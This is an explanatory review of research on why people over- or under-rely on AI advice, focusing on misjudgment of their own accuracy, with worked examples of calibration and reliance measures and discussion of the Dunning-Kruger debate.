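# Correcting users' misjudgment of their own ability to improve their reliance on AI

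## How a person chooses between their own answer and an AI's

Many people now get advice from an AI system on questions they could also answer themselves, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or whether an applicant will repay a loan. Both the person and the AI make mistakes, so when they disagree, the person has to decide whose answer to use. Researchers in human-AI decision-making study how people make this choice and why they often make it badly. People may choose badly because they misjudge the AI or because they misjudge themselves. Even someone who knows exactly how accurate the AI is can use it badly if they are wrong about their own accuracy.

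*The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) describes an experiment in which a simple statistical equation played the role of the AI. Students at Ohio State University were asked to imagine that they were new attorneys predicting the opinions of possible jurors, who were real respondents to a 1993 survey. The students saw five facts about each juror (age, party, drinking, religious attendance and view of premarital sex) and predicted whether that person would let a terminally ill patient end their own life. Some students could click a button to see the equation's prediction. The researchers told these students that the equation had been right for 77% of a similar group and might do slightly worse on new people. This was accurate, as the equation was right for 74% of the jurors set aside for the experiment.

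The students opened the prediction on only 43% of trials, or 30% if they had received feedback on their answers in an earlier round. They got 65% of the jurors right but reported an average confidence of about 76%. Sieck and Arkes then asked them to estimate how often they and the equation had each been right in the cases where they thought they had disagreed with it. The two estimates had to add up to 100%, since there were only two possible answers. Students who had received no feedback thought they had been right in 61% of these disagreements, but they had been right in about 24%.

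The students had an accurate figure for the equation but misjudged their own accuracy. Sieck and Arkes did not ask whether the students believed the 77%, and students who disliked statistics also opened the prediction less often (the correlation was 0.54), so overconfidence is probably not the whole explanation. But a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, which Sieck and Arkes describe, had found the same pattern. People had to pick which of three baseball players had won an award in each of 19 years. The experimenters told them that always choosing the player from the highest-placed team would be right about 75% of the time. People who had done well on a baseball quiz were more confident, used the rule less and got fewer answers right than people who had done badly.

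### Reliance, trust and beliefs about oneself

Reliance is a behaviour, whether a person takes advice, while trust is an attitude towards the source of that advice. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. People can trust a system without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but have no alternative. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reviewed studies that measured both trust and reliance and concluded that the correlation is too weak to use either as a measure of the other. A questionnaire showing that users trust an AI more is therefore weak evidence that they use it better.

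Over-reliance means following wrong advice to a wrong answer, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice and ending with a wrong answer. Older research on automation calls these roughly "misuse" and "disuse". Appropriate reliance means taking the advice when it is right and keeping one's own answer when the advice is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance and found that definitions were still fragmented. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, counts over-reliance only when someone who was already correct adopts a wrong answer. By that definition, people were misled in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right, and they missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help. These percentages have different denominators, so comparing them does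 not reveal which failure led to more wrong answers.

People also hold two kinds of beliefs about their own accuracy. Self-confidence is the probability a person gives to one answer being right, and self-assessment is their estimate of their accuracy over a set of questions. The same person can get these wrong in opposite directions. Sieck and Arkes note that confidence in individual answers is often too high, while the estimate people give after finishing a series is lower and often too low.

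To see how advice affects a decision, researchers usually need to know what the person would have answered without it. The common method is a two-stage decision, in which the person answers alone, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. Raees and Papangelis found this sequential format in 20 of their 22 studies. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), for example, 75 participants looked at a series of pictures and later had to say, 40 times, which of two images they had seen before. Each time, they chose an image, rated their confidence from complete guessing to complete certainty, read an algorithm's suggestion and chose again. The first choice, the advice and the final choice can each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible patterns. Under-reliance is a wrong first choice followed by correct advice and a wrong final choice. Over-reliance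 is a correct first choice followed by wrong advice and a wrong final choice. With only the final choice recorded, the experimenters could not have distinguished people misled by the advice from people who would have made the same mistake alone.

People also have to rate their confidence before they see the advice. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that seeing advice raised people's confidence in both themselves and the AI, so a rating taken afterwards partly measures the effect of the advice.

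### When to follow the AI

Suppose a question has two possible answers. The AI is right with probability *a* and the person with probability *h*, and for now assume that their errors are independent, so that the AI is no more likely to be wrong on questions the person gets wrong. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. The AI alone is right with probability a(1 − h), and the person alone with probability h(1 − a). Given a disagreement, the probability that the AI is right is

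a(1 − h) / (a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)).

This is above one half when a(1 − h) > h(1 − a), which simplifies to a > h. So a person who knows nothing more about the particular question should follow the AI exactly when it is more accurate than they are.

The rule depends on the person's accuracy and the AI's, and people have only their own estimates of both. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time and a person knows this. The person is right 60% of the time but believes the figure is 80%. By their own estimate, the AI should be right in only 43% of disagreements, so they keep their own answer. In fact it is right in 0.30 / 0.45, or 67%, of them. Over 400 questions there will be 180 disagreements, and the AI will be right in 120 of them. Keeping their own answer every time is under-reliance, and it leaves this person with 240 correct answers instead of the 300 they would get by always following the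 AI.

A second person using the same AI is right 85% of the time but believes they are right only 65% of the time. They expect the AI to be right in 62% of disagreements, so they switch to its answer whenever they disagree. The AI is actually right in 0.1125 / 0.325, or 35%, of those cases. Over 400 questions, they disagree with the AI 130 times and abandon a correct answer 85 times, finishing with 300 correct answers instead of the 340 they would have had alone. This person over-relies on the AI even though they know its average accuracy exactly. The first person knows it too, so teaching either of them more about it would not help.

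Independence is a strong assumption, because a person and an AI often work from the same information and make mistakes on the same cases. Dropping the assumption changes the percentages but not the rule. The cases where both are right count equally toward *a* and *h*, so *a* − *h* is always the share of cases where only the AI is right minus the share where only the person is, however much their errors overlap. For the same *a* − *h*, more overlap means fewer disagreements, and the more accurate of the two is right in a larger share of them. If the two disagree on a share *D* of the questions, the AI is right on 1/2 + (*a* − *h*)/(2*D*) of those.

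The juror experiment shows the size of the effect. Students without the button were right about 62% of the time and matched the equation, which they never saw, on 75% of trials. If their errors had been independent of the equation's, they would have matched it on only 56% of trials, and the equation would have been right in 64% of disagreements. Putting the actual disagreement rate of 25% into the formula raises the 64% to 74%, close to the three-quarters of disagreements in which the equation was right among students who had access to it. A student who knew both accuracies but assumed independent errors would therefore have underestimated how often overriding the equation was a mistake.

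### Where the idea came from

The idea that people weigh a belief about the machine against a belief about themselves comes from research on industrial automation, particularly John Lee and Neville Moray's 1992 and 1994 studies of a simulated pasteurization plant. Participants ran two pumps and a heater, and could control each one automatically or by hand. According to Yang and colleagues, participants in the 1992 study completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a 10-point scale after every trial. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply when it failed.

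The 1994 study added the operators' confidence in their own manual control and modelled the choice between manual and automatic control as trust set against self-confidence. According to Lee and See's summary, operators with high self-confidence and low trust leaned towards manual control. Low self-confidence went with more use of the automatic controller. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee's 1992 dissertation on the same plant, reports that a time-series model explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used each of the three controllers, and that a further experiment with different faults replicated the finding. Self-confidence alone does not account for these percentages, because the model also included each operator's standing bias towards manual or automatic control, and operators tended to stay with whatever they had been using.

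Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, later wrote the comparison as an equation in which an operator's preference for automation at a given moment equals trust minus self-confidence. The operator switches to automation only when this preference rises past one threshold, and to manual control only when it falls past another. Trust follows the operator's belief about the automation's capability, and self-confidence follows their belief about their own capability by hand. When both beliefs are accurate, the preference settles around the automation's true capability minus the operator's (a − h).

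Gao and Lee's model also suggests why a person's misjudgment of their own ability could last. In their simulated plant, every trial began under automatic control, so operators always saw how the automation performed, but they could observe their own manual performance only by taking over. Giving the simulated operators a low initial opinion of the automation had little effect on their reliance, because they soon saw evidence against it, whereas a low initial opinion of their own manual skill had a large effect. An operator who doubts their own skill hands over control and then has no chance to find out that the doubt was wrong. This result comes from the simulation, and Gao and Lee did not test it by changing what real operators believed about themselves.

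The original finding has held up in other tasks. Patton ran experiments in which people managed a warehouse or looked for hostile ships, and they again used the automation more when they had higher trust in it and lower self-confidence. Lee and See also cite an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which the automation was based on the participants' own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. Participants had no reason to favour either under the comparison rule, but they had more confidence in themselves.

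These results are mostly correlations between ratings and behaviour, and the ratings are not probabilities. An operator who rates trust at 7 and self-confidence at 6 does not necessarily think the automation is more accurate. Lee and Moray also used "self-confidence" to mean an operator's view of their manual control in general, which is closer to self-assessment than to confidence in a single answer. The plant studies therefore support the claim that people weigh their trust in the automation against their confidence in themselves, but testing whether errors in self-judgment do more damage than errors about the AI requires different experiments.

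### Why average accuracy is not enough

Someone who correctly compares their own average accuracy with the AI's will still make many mistakes. Sieck and Arkes discuss a diagnostic aid that is right 87% of the time and a physician who is right 74% of the time. The physician cannot tell from these averages whether the aid is right and they are wrong about a particular patient. If the errors are independent, a physician who always defers to the aid will give up a correct diagnosis in about 30% of disagreements.

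Doing better takes confidence that rises and falls with the chance of being right. Go back to the person who is right 60% of the time, and suppose that this average hides two sorts of question: a quarter on which they are right 90% of the time and three-quarters on which they are guessing, at 50%. The AI is right 75% of the time on both. If the person can tell the two sorts apart, they should keep their own answer on the first and take the AI's on the second, which gives 315 correct answers out of 400. Always following the AI gives 300. A person who knows only that they average 60% has no way to get the extra 15. (The AI's accuracy usually varies from case to case as well, and then the comparison has to use both figures for the case at hand.)

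People seem to choose case by case. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants rated their confidence in an initial answer from 1 to 5 before seeing the AI's prediction. They adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time at the lowest rating and 35.9% at the highest, and the relationship remained after the analysis controlled for whether the person and the AI were right. Choosing this way is sensible if people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. In the juror experiment, the difference for students without access to the equation was on average only 3 or 4 percentage points.

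## Measuring how well people judge their own accuracy

People who decide case by case whether to follow an AI need to be more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. To test this, a researcher has to collect each person's answers without AI help, along with a confidence rating for each answer, and then ask them to estimate their total score.

### Collecting the answers

The person works through a set of questions alone and states the probability that each answer is right. With two options, this probability should never be below 50%, because anyone less sure than that should pick the other option. With four options, the minimum is 25%. The researcher gives no feedback during the set, since people who learn which answers were wrong can count them instead of estimating. At the end, the person estimates how many they got right. Their estimate minus their true score is positive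 if they overestimated themselves and negative if they underestimated.

Many psychologists instead ask people how they rank against others. In *The Trouble with Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) distinguish overestimating one's own performance from "overplacement", which is wrongly believing that one did better than other people. On hard tasks, people often overestimate their own performance but believe they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they often underestimate it but believe they did better. For decisions about relying on AI, it is better to ask people how many answers they got right, because someone who outranks most other people may still be less accurate than the AI.

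### Four scores from ten answers

The table shows ten two-option questions answered by an imaginary person. The last two columns record what happened when an AI then gave advice.

| Question | Confidence | First answer | AI's advice | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | right | right | right |
| 2 | 90% | right | right | right |
| 3 | 90% | right | wrong | right |
| 4 | 90% | wrong | right | wrong |
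| 5 | 70% | right | right | right |
| 6 | 70% | wrong | right | wrong |
| 7 | 70% | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 8 | 60% | right | right | right |
| 9 | 60% | right | wrong | wrong |
| 10 | 60% | wrong | right | right |

The simplest score is the signed bias:

signed bias = average confidence − accuracy.

Confidence minus accuracy is 0.75 − 0.60 = +0.15, so the person is overconfident by 15 percentage points. If they guess afterwards that they got 5 out of 10 when they actually got 6, they have also underestimated their score by one. Researchers therefore have to record both figures, since neither can replace the other.

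The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)².

A lower score is better. A right answer at 90% adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. The ten answers add up to 2.59, for a score of 0.259. Someone who wrote 50% next to every answer would score 0.25, so by this measure the person's ratings are slightly worse than no ratings.

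Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy separately at each level of confidence. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, use it as their main measure of human self-confidence. The researcher sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

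ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy in group − average confidence in group|.

The person was right on three of the four answers given at 90%, one of the three at 70% and two of the three at 60%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15, 0.37 and 0.07. Weighting each gap by its share of the ten answers gives an ECE of 0.06 + 0.11 + 0.02 = 0.19. The signed bias is smaller because the slight underconfidence at 60% cancels some of the overconfidence at 70% and 90%.

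Discrimination needs its own score, and the usual one is the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of right answers above some confidence cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it, as the cut-off moves. There is an easier way to get the same number. Pair every right answer with every wrong one and count how often the right answer had the higher confidence, with ties counting as half:

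AUC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + half the tied pairs) / all pairs.

Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The person is more confident in the right answer in 10 pairs and equally confident in both answers in 7. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is 13.5 / 24 = 0.56. An AUC of 0.5 means confidence is unrelated to being right, and 1 means the person is always more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

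Ten answers are far too few to judge a real person, and ECE is especially misleading in small samples because chance gaps between confidence and accuracy increase it in either direction. Suppose a perfectly calibrated person gives five answers each at 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% confidence. Their ECE over these 20 answers will be about 0.15 on average, though their true error is zero. A researcher who compares ECE between people or groups should therefore use the same number of answers and the same grouping for everyone.

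Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, had 128 people predict incomes in 20 cases without AI help, then used a threshold to class them as overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They classed 90.6% as overconfident and 0.8% (one person) as underconfident, even though participants had been told whether their answers were right. Someone who is right 70% of the time in the long run will typically score about 10 percentage points above or below that on 20 cases, so some of the individual labels are probably wrong. But chance would make about as many people look underconfident as overconfident, so it cannot explain why so many more were classed as overconfident.

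Ma and colleagues also label single answers, calling high confidence in a wrong answer overconfident and low confidence in a right answer underconfident. These labels are useful for sorting cases, but they do not show that a person is miscalibrated. A perfectly calibrated person is wrong on 30% of the answers they give with 70% confidence, and if 70% counts as high, all of those wrong answers are labeled overconfident.

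### Calibration without discrimination

A person can be perfectly calibrated and still have no idea which of their answers are wrong. The person in the earlier example averages 60% because they are right 90% of the time on a quarter of the questions and 50% of the time on the rest. If they say "60%" every time, their ECE is zero, because 60% of their answers are right, but their AUC is only 0.5. If they can tell the two kinds of question apart and say "90%" for the first and "50%" for the second, their ECE is still zero, but their AUC rises to 0.66 and their Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.21.

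If ECE were the only measure, someone who always reports 60% confidence and someone who reports either 90% or 50% would count as equally good judges of their own accuracy. But with the AI that is right 75% of the time, the second person can get 315 of 400 answers right, while the first can get at most 300.

The opposite fault is easier to repair. A person who can tell the questions apart but says "100%" and "80%" has an ECE of 0.25. Because both figures are above the AI's 75%, they never take its advice and finish with 240 correct answers. But their AUC is still 0.66, and if they learn that their "80%" answers are right only half the time, they can take the AI's advice on those questions and reach 315. There is no such fix for the person who always says 60%, because their ratings don't show which answers to give up. A method that only lowers everybody's confidence by the same amount can reduce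 ECE without changing AUC, so an experiment on correcting self-confidence should report both.

### Measuring what people do with the advice

The scores so far measure what people believe about their answers. Reliance needs separate measures. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), an experiment on whether people who overestimate themselves reject AI advice, uses five that are common in the field. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced the last two, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). The right-hand column applies all five measures to the ten questions above.

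| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | final answers that match the AI's / all answers | 7/10 |
| Switch fraction | switches to the AI's answer / initial disagreements | 2/5 |
| Accuracy on initial disagreements | correct final answers after a disagreement / initial disagreements | 2/5 |
| Relative AI reliance | switches from wrong to right / cases where the person was wrong and the AI right | 1/3 |
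| Relative self-reliance | right answers kept / cases where the person was right and the AI wrong | 1/2 |

The agreement and switch fractions do not depend on who was right. The person in the example ended up agreeing with the AI on 70% of questions. One of their two switches corrected a mistake and the other created one, so they still got six questions right, the same as without the AI and one fewer than the AI alone.

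RAIR and RSR have to be read together. Someone who always switches to the AI's answer scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and someone who never switches scores the reverse. Only a person who can tell good advice from bad scores high on both. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR by 0.3% to 32.9% compared with explanations based only on features. But they also lowered RSR by 0.8% to 19.8% compared with feature-based explanations or none. People mainly followed the AI more, whether or not it was right, which would have looked like an improvement if only RAIR had been reported.

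Both measures also use few cases per person. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the AI was wrong on two questions in each set of six, so a participant's RSR for one set could only be 0, one half or 1. It could not be computed at all if the participant had got both questions wrong alone. Averages over many participants are usable, but one person's RSR from such a set means very little.

Researchers also define over-reliance and under-reliance in ways that give very different percentages for the same behaviour. Ma and colleagues count over-reliance whenever a person ends up agreeing with a wrong AI, even if the person had already chosen that answer alone. By their definition, the person in the table over-relied on two of the three questions the AI got wrong (7 and 9), although the advice didn't change the answer to question 7. If over-reliance means giving up a right answer, only question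 9 counts, which is one of the two questions where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. Under-reliance is two out of seven if the denominator is every question the AI got right, and two out of three if it is every mistake the AI could have corrected. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 compared only the final answer with the advice, and 10 also considered the first answer.

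### Estimating unaided and AI-assisted scores

A researcher who asks "how many did you get right?" after a two-stage task has to specify which stage's answers the question covers. He et al. asked people to estimate their score "after receiving AI advice" and compared the estimate with their final score, which already depends on how they used the advice.

Suppose two people each get three out of six questions right alone, and each guesses that they finished with four. One accepts the AI's correct advice on two questions and finishes with five. The other rejects all the advice and finishes with three. This method compares their guesses with their final scores, so it classifies the first as an underestimator and the second as an overestimator, although they have the same ability and gave the same estimate. The second person counts as an overestimator only because rejecting good advice kept their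 score at three. Some association between overestimation and under-reliance would therefore appear with this method even if people's beliefs about their own ability had no effect on whether they took advice.

People should estimate their unaided accuracy, preferably before they see any advice, because that is what is compared with the AI's accuracy. Estimates of assisted scores are useful for other questions, such as whether people take credit for a chatbot's answers.

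### The Dunning-Kruger pattern

The best-known claim about self-assessment is that the people who do worst on a task overestimate themselves the most. *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) tested this claim in four studies of Cornell University undergraduates. In the first, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and their scores measured how closely they agreed with professional comedians. The other three used a 20-question logic test (45 students), a 20-question grammar test (84 students) and ten logic puzzles about which cards to turn over to check a rule (140 students). In each study the students estimated how they ranked against their peers, and in the last three they also estimated how many questions they had answered correctly.

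Kruger and Dunning then divided the students into quarters by score. Over the four studies, the bottom quarter averaged the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd. They also overestimated their scores. They thought they had 14.2 right on the logic test and 12.9 on the grammar test, when they had 9.6 and 9.2. On the card puzzles, they thought they had solved 5.5 out of ten but had solved 0.3. The top quarter underestimated their rank but estimated their scores more accurately. On the grammar test, they guessed 16.9 and got 16.4.

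Kruger and Dunning explain this as a "dual burden". A person who does not know the rules of grammar makes mistakes and, for the same reason, cannot recognize them. Two further tests supported this. Several weeks after the grammar test, the researchers asked the bottom and top quarters to grade five other students' papers. The bottom quarter's grades followed the true scores less closely (an average correlation of 0.37, against 0.66 for the top quarter), and these students did not lower their opinion of their own papers after seeing better ones. After the card puzzles, a random half of the students spent about ten minutes learning how to solve them and then went back over their own tests. The trained students from the bottom quarter lowered their estimate of their own score from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained ones raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

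### The statistical dispute

Critics replied that the quartile pattern would appear even if poor performers had no special difficulty in judging themselves. Suppose people have no idea how they rank but tend to think they are better than average, so their guesses average the 65th percentile in every group. The bottom quarter, which is at about the 12th percentile on average, would overestimate by over 50 points, while the top quarter, at about the 88th, would underestimate by just over 20. Kruger and Dunning had argued that regression to the mean could not explain their results because the errors were so much larger at the bottom than at the top. Regression combined with a general belief in being better than average produces that imbalance.

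Krueger and Mueller (a different Krueger) made this argument in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002). They replicated the pattern but found no evidence that the skills they measured explained it, and the imbalance disappeared once they removed either regression or the better-than-average effect from the data. Edward Nuhfer and colleagues later showed that random numbers can produce similar charts. A member of that team reported in Scientific American that nearly 80% of unskilled students had estimated their ability fairly well. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020) pointed out that if low scorers judge themselves worse, their estimates should scatter more widely around the trend, or the trend should bend at the low end. They compared measured and self-estimated intelligence in 929 people and found neither.

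The blog Economics from the Top Down (2022) calls the Dunning-Kruger effect a statistical artefact that has nothing to do with psychology, because the test score enters the comparison twice, once by itself and once as part of the error in people's self-estimates. That conclusion is too strong. In random data, self-estimates are unrelated to actual ability, and if the same were true of real people, it would be an important fact about them.

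Regression does not explain some of the other evidence for the defence. The training experiment changed people's estimates of a test they had already taken, while their scores on that test stayed the same. Luck also does not explain why a group that solved 0.3 puzzles on average believed it had solved 5.5. But the training taught students how to solve the puzzles they were re-marking, so it shows that people need the relevant knowledge to spot their mistakes on that kind of problem, not that low scorers are generally worse at monitoring themselves.

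Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths (2021) took a position between the two sides. In their model, a person starts with a belief about their own ability and adjusts it using an imperfect sense of whether each answer was right. Even if they reason perfectly from this evidence, their estimates are pulled towards the starting belief, which is enough to produce the basic pattern. But in large new samples on grammar and logic, the model fitted better when low scorers were worse than high scorers at telling which of their answers were right. This suggests that part of the dual burden is real, at least on tests where the skill is mostly knowing the rules.

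Someone who only needs to find the people who overestimate themselves can leave much of this dispute unsettled. Replication Index, a blog on statistics in psychology, notes that the phrase "regression to the mean" has caused a lot of confusion, and it covers two different problems. First, people know little about their ability, so their estimates cluster around the same middling value. A weak performer who guesses this way really is overestimating themselves, whatever the cause, and may keep answers they should give up. Second, luck in the test score makes people look like overestimators when they are not. A low score is also a poor substitute for measuring the error in people's self-estimates directly, since by the Scientific American figure most low scorers are not far wrong about themselves.

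### How luck creates overestimators

Suppose everyone in an experiment is right exactly 60% of the time. They answer six questions, and everyone guesses that they got four right, the nearest whole number to the 3.6 they should expect, so nobody misjudges their ability. By luck alone, 23% of them will score five or six and look like underestimators, with an average accuracy of 87%. Another 46% will score three or less and look like overestimators, with an average of 42%. If everyone then answers six more questions, with no intervention, both groups will average 60%. The "overestimators" will appear to have improved by 18 points and the "underestimators" to have got worse by 27.

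Their self-assessment also seems to improve. Among the people whose first guess was wrong, the average distance between guess and score was 1.4 questions. If they all guess a score of four again, that average falls to just under 1.0, even though no one has learned anything.

The British Psychological Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* calls the mistake "double dipping", because researchers use the same test score both to rank people by ability and to decide whether they overestimated themselves. A study by He and colleagues, for example, found that 46 of the 63 people in its lowest-scoring group had overestimated their score, compared with 7 of the 63 in the highest. In an imaginary experiment where everyone is equally able and equally well informed, the people in the lowest-scoring quarter would still all have overestimated their scores.

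Researchers can sort people by their results on one set of questions and measure their overestimation on another, so that luck on the first set doesn't affect the measurement. Longer sets also reduce the effect of luck. For someone who is right 60% of the time, the typical chance error in measured accuracy is 20 percentage points over six questions and about 6 over sixty. He and colleagues picked people by their error on a short test, gave them a tutorial and tested them again. An experiment like this also needs an untreated group picked in the same way, because only the difference between the two groups' changes can be attributed to the treatment.

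## Finding out whether users misjudge themselves or the AI

A designer who sees users rejecting good advice needs to know whether to correct their beliefs about themselves or about the AI. One way to find out is to have users answer a set of questions alone, then estimate how many they got right and how many the AI would get right on the same questions. Comparing each estimate with the actual score shows how far off it is.

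### Splitting the error

As before, *a* is the AI's true accuracy and *h* is the person's. Write *a′* and *h′* for what the person believes these figures to be. People who compare themselves with the AI act on the perceived gap, a′ − h′, when they should act on the true gap, a − h. Their error is the difference between the two gaps, and it splits into two parts:

(a′ − h′) − (a − h) = (a′ − a) − (h′ − h).

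A user's error about the gap between the AI's accuracy and their own equals their error about the AI minus their error about themselves. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, but a user, Anna, believes it is right 70% of the time. She is right 60% of the time but believes she is right 80%. The true gap is 15 points in the AI's favour, but she sees a gap of 10 points in her own favour. Her error is therefore 25 points, 20 of which come from misjudging herself.

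The table adds three more imaginary users of the same AI. A negative number means the user rates the AI too low relative to themselves.

| User | Own accuracy (true / believed) | AI's accuracy (true / believed) | Error in the gap | Part due to the AI | Part due to self-assessment | Whose answers they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% / 80% | 75% / 70% | −25 | −5 | −20 | own (a mistake) |
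| Ben | 60% / 65% | 75% / 55% | −25 | −20 | −5 | own (a mistake) |
| Carla | 60% / 80% | 75% / 90% | −5 | +15 | −20 | the AI's (correct) |
| David | 85% / 70% | 75% / 80% | +20 | +5 | +15 | the AI's (a mistake) |

Anna and Ben behave identically, but they need different help. If Anna learns that the AI is 75% accurate, she will still keep her own answers because she thinks she is 80% accurate. The same information would correct Ben's mistake. Carla overestimates both herself and the AI, but she makes the right choice because the two errors nearly cancel. Teaching her only the AI's true accuracy would make her worse off, since she would then think she was more accurate than the AI.

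The smaller of a user's two errors can also be worth correcting. A user might estimate the AI's accuracy at 72% and their own at 74%, when the true figures are 75% and 60%. They overestimate themselves by 14 points and underestimate the AI by only 3, but correcting either estimate would be enough to change their choice.

Luck also distorts measurements of how users judge themselves more than measurements of how they judge the AI. A developer can test an AI on thousands of cases, but a participant in an experiment may answer only 20, and a researcher will count a lucky or unlucky score on those 20 as an error of self-assessment. Short tests therefore make self-assessment look like a bigger problem than it is. Averaging the signed errors of many users removes most of this distortion, because good and bad luck cancel out, but averaging the sizes of the errors does not.

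Finally, people may not act on their estimates. A researcher can check this by predicting each user's choices from their estimates of their own accuracy and the AI's. If a user rates the AI as more accurate but still keeps their own answer in most disagreements, correcting either estimate probably won't help, and the researcher should look for another cause.

The experiments below did not carry out this whole diagnosis. Most of them asked for confidence on a low-to-high scale, and a rating of "5 out of 7" can't be subtracted from an accuracy of 60%. They do provide evidence on whether self-confidence affects reliance, whether it matters more than beliefs about the AI, and whether users who misjudge their own ability give wrong answers as a result.

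### Self-confidence and the use of advice

The earliest studies concerned decision aids, which were usually simple formulas or rules. Sieck and Arkes describe a 1996 study in which Whitecotton asked professional financial analysts to forecast company earnings with the help of an aid. The analysts rated their confidence after a couple of practice trials and before the real task. Those with more confidence relied less on the aid. The timing is a strength, because using the aid during the task could not have affected the earlier ratings. But Whitecotton measured confidence rather than overconfidence, and a confident analyst who ignores an aid may be a better forecaster.

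The 1986 baseball experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen avoids that problem, since the people who knew more about baseball got fewer right answers. Everyone saw the same statistics for each player (batting average, home runs, runs batted in and the team's position) and heard the same figure for the rule's accuracy, though they may not all have believed it equally. However, the experimenters grouped people by their knowledge of baseball, which can affect behaviour in ways other than through overconfidence. Fans may enjoy working out the answer, or feel they ought to use what they know. Sieck and Arkes regard both studies as correlational support for the idea that overconfidence makes people neglect decision aids.

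Recent experiments show the same relationship with AI systems and measure it case by case. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, from April 2026, includes an analysis of 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 master's students solving visual puzzles. Each extra point of confidence on the five-point scale went with about 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer (95% confidence interval: 25% to 55%). Odds are the chance of adopting the answer divided by the chance of not adopting it, so a student with a 60% chance of adopting it would have about a 47% chance if they were one point more confident.

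The analysis was exploratory and the sample was small. The researchers also warn that the relationship does not show that people relied on the AI well, because resisting advice helps when the advice is wrong and hurts when it is right. A person could produce the same 42% with excellent self-knowledge or with none.

### Comparing the two beliefs

Showing that self-assessment matters more than beliefs about the AI requires a study of both. In the best-known one, *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded that people's self-confidence, not their confidence in the AI, drives whether they accept or reject its suggestions.

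*Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this experiment, in which 100 people who knew the rules of chess solved 30 puzzles. Players chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion and made a final move. They then learned whether the final move was advantageous, and rated their own and the AI's ability to make good chess moves, each on a five-point scale. For half of the players, the AI gave good suggestions 80% of the time for the first 20 puzzles and 20% of the time for the last 10. For the other half, the order was reversed. A good suggestion was the best available move, and a bad one was the seventh best, which the researchers made sure was always harmful.

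Chong and colleagues also found that players often blamed themselves for bad results and fell into a "vicious cycle" of relying on a poorly performing AI. The feedback may have encouraged this because it told players only whether their final move was good. Someone who gave up a good move for the AI's bad one learned that "this move was disadvantageous" and had to work out whose fault it was. A player who takes the blame then underrates their own ability and still overrates the AI. Chong and colleagues varied the AI's performance but did not separately vary self-confidence, so the experiment cannot show how much each belief contributed to the bad reliance.

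Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, varied how accurate people were told the AI was. They asked 121 people to read short summaries of companies' earnings calls and predict whether each company's share price would rise or fall over three days. Participants answered by moving a slider between −100 and 100, and its distance from zero was used as the measure of their self-confidence. They then saw an AI's prediction with a stated accuracy of either 51% or 80%, chosen at random for each question. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer when it differed from their own.

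| Self-confidence | AI's stated accuracy 51% | AI's stated accuracy 80% | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 16% | 30% | 23% |
| Low | 40% | 45% | 42% |
| Both | 27% | 36% | 32% |

Self-confidence made a difference of 19 percentage points to people's willingness to follow the AI, and the AI's stated accuracy made a difference of 9. Confident people were less willing to follow an AI described as 80% accurate than unsure people were to follow one described as 51% accurate. This is the most striking result in favour of the claim, but the two differences are hard to compare. The researchers split self-confidence at the middle of the range they found, but chose the two accuracy figures themselves, and a wider pair might have produced a bigger difference. People may also have doubted a stated accuracy that kept changing from one question to the next. Finally, only the stated accuracy was assigned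 at random. People were probably less confident on harder questions, where taking advice makes more sense anyway.

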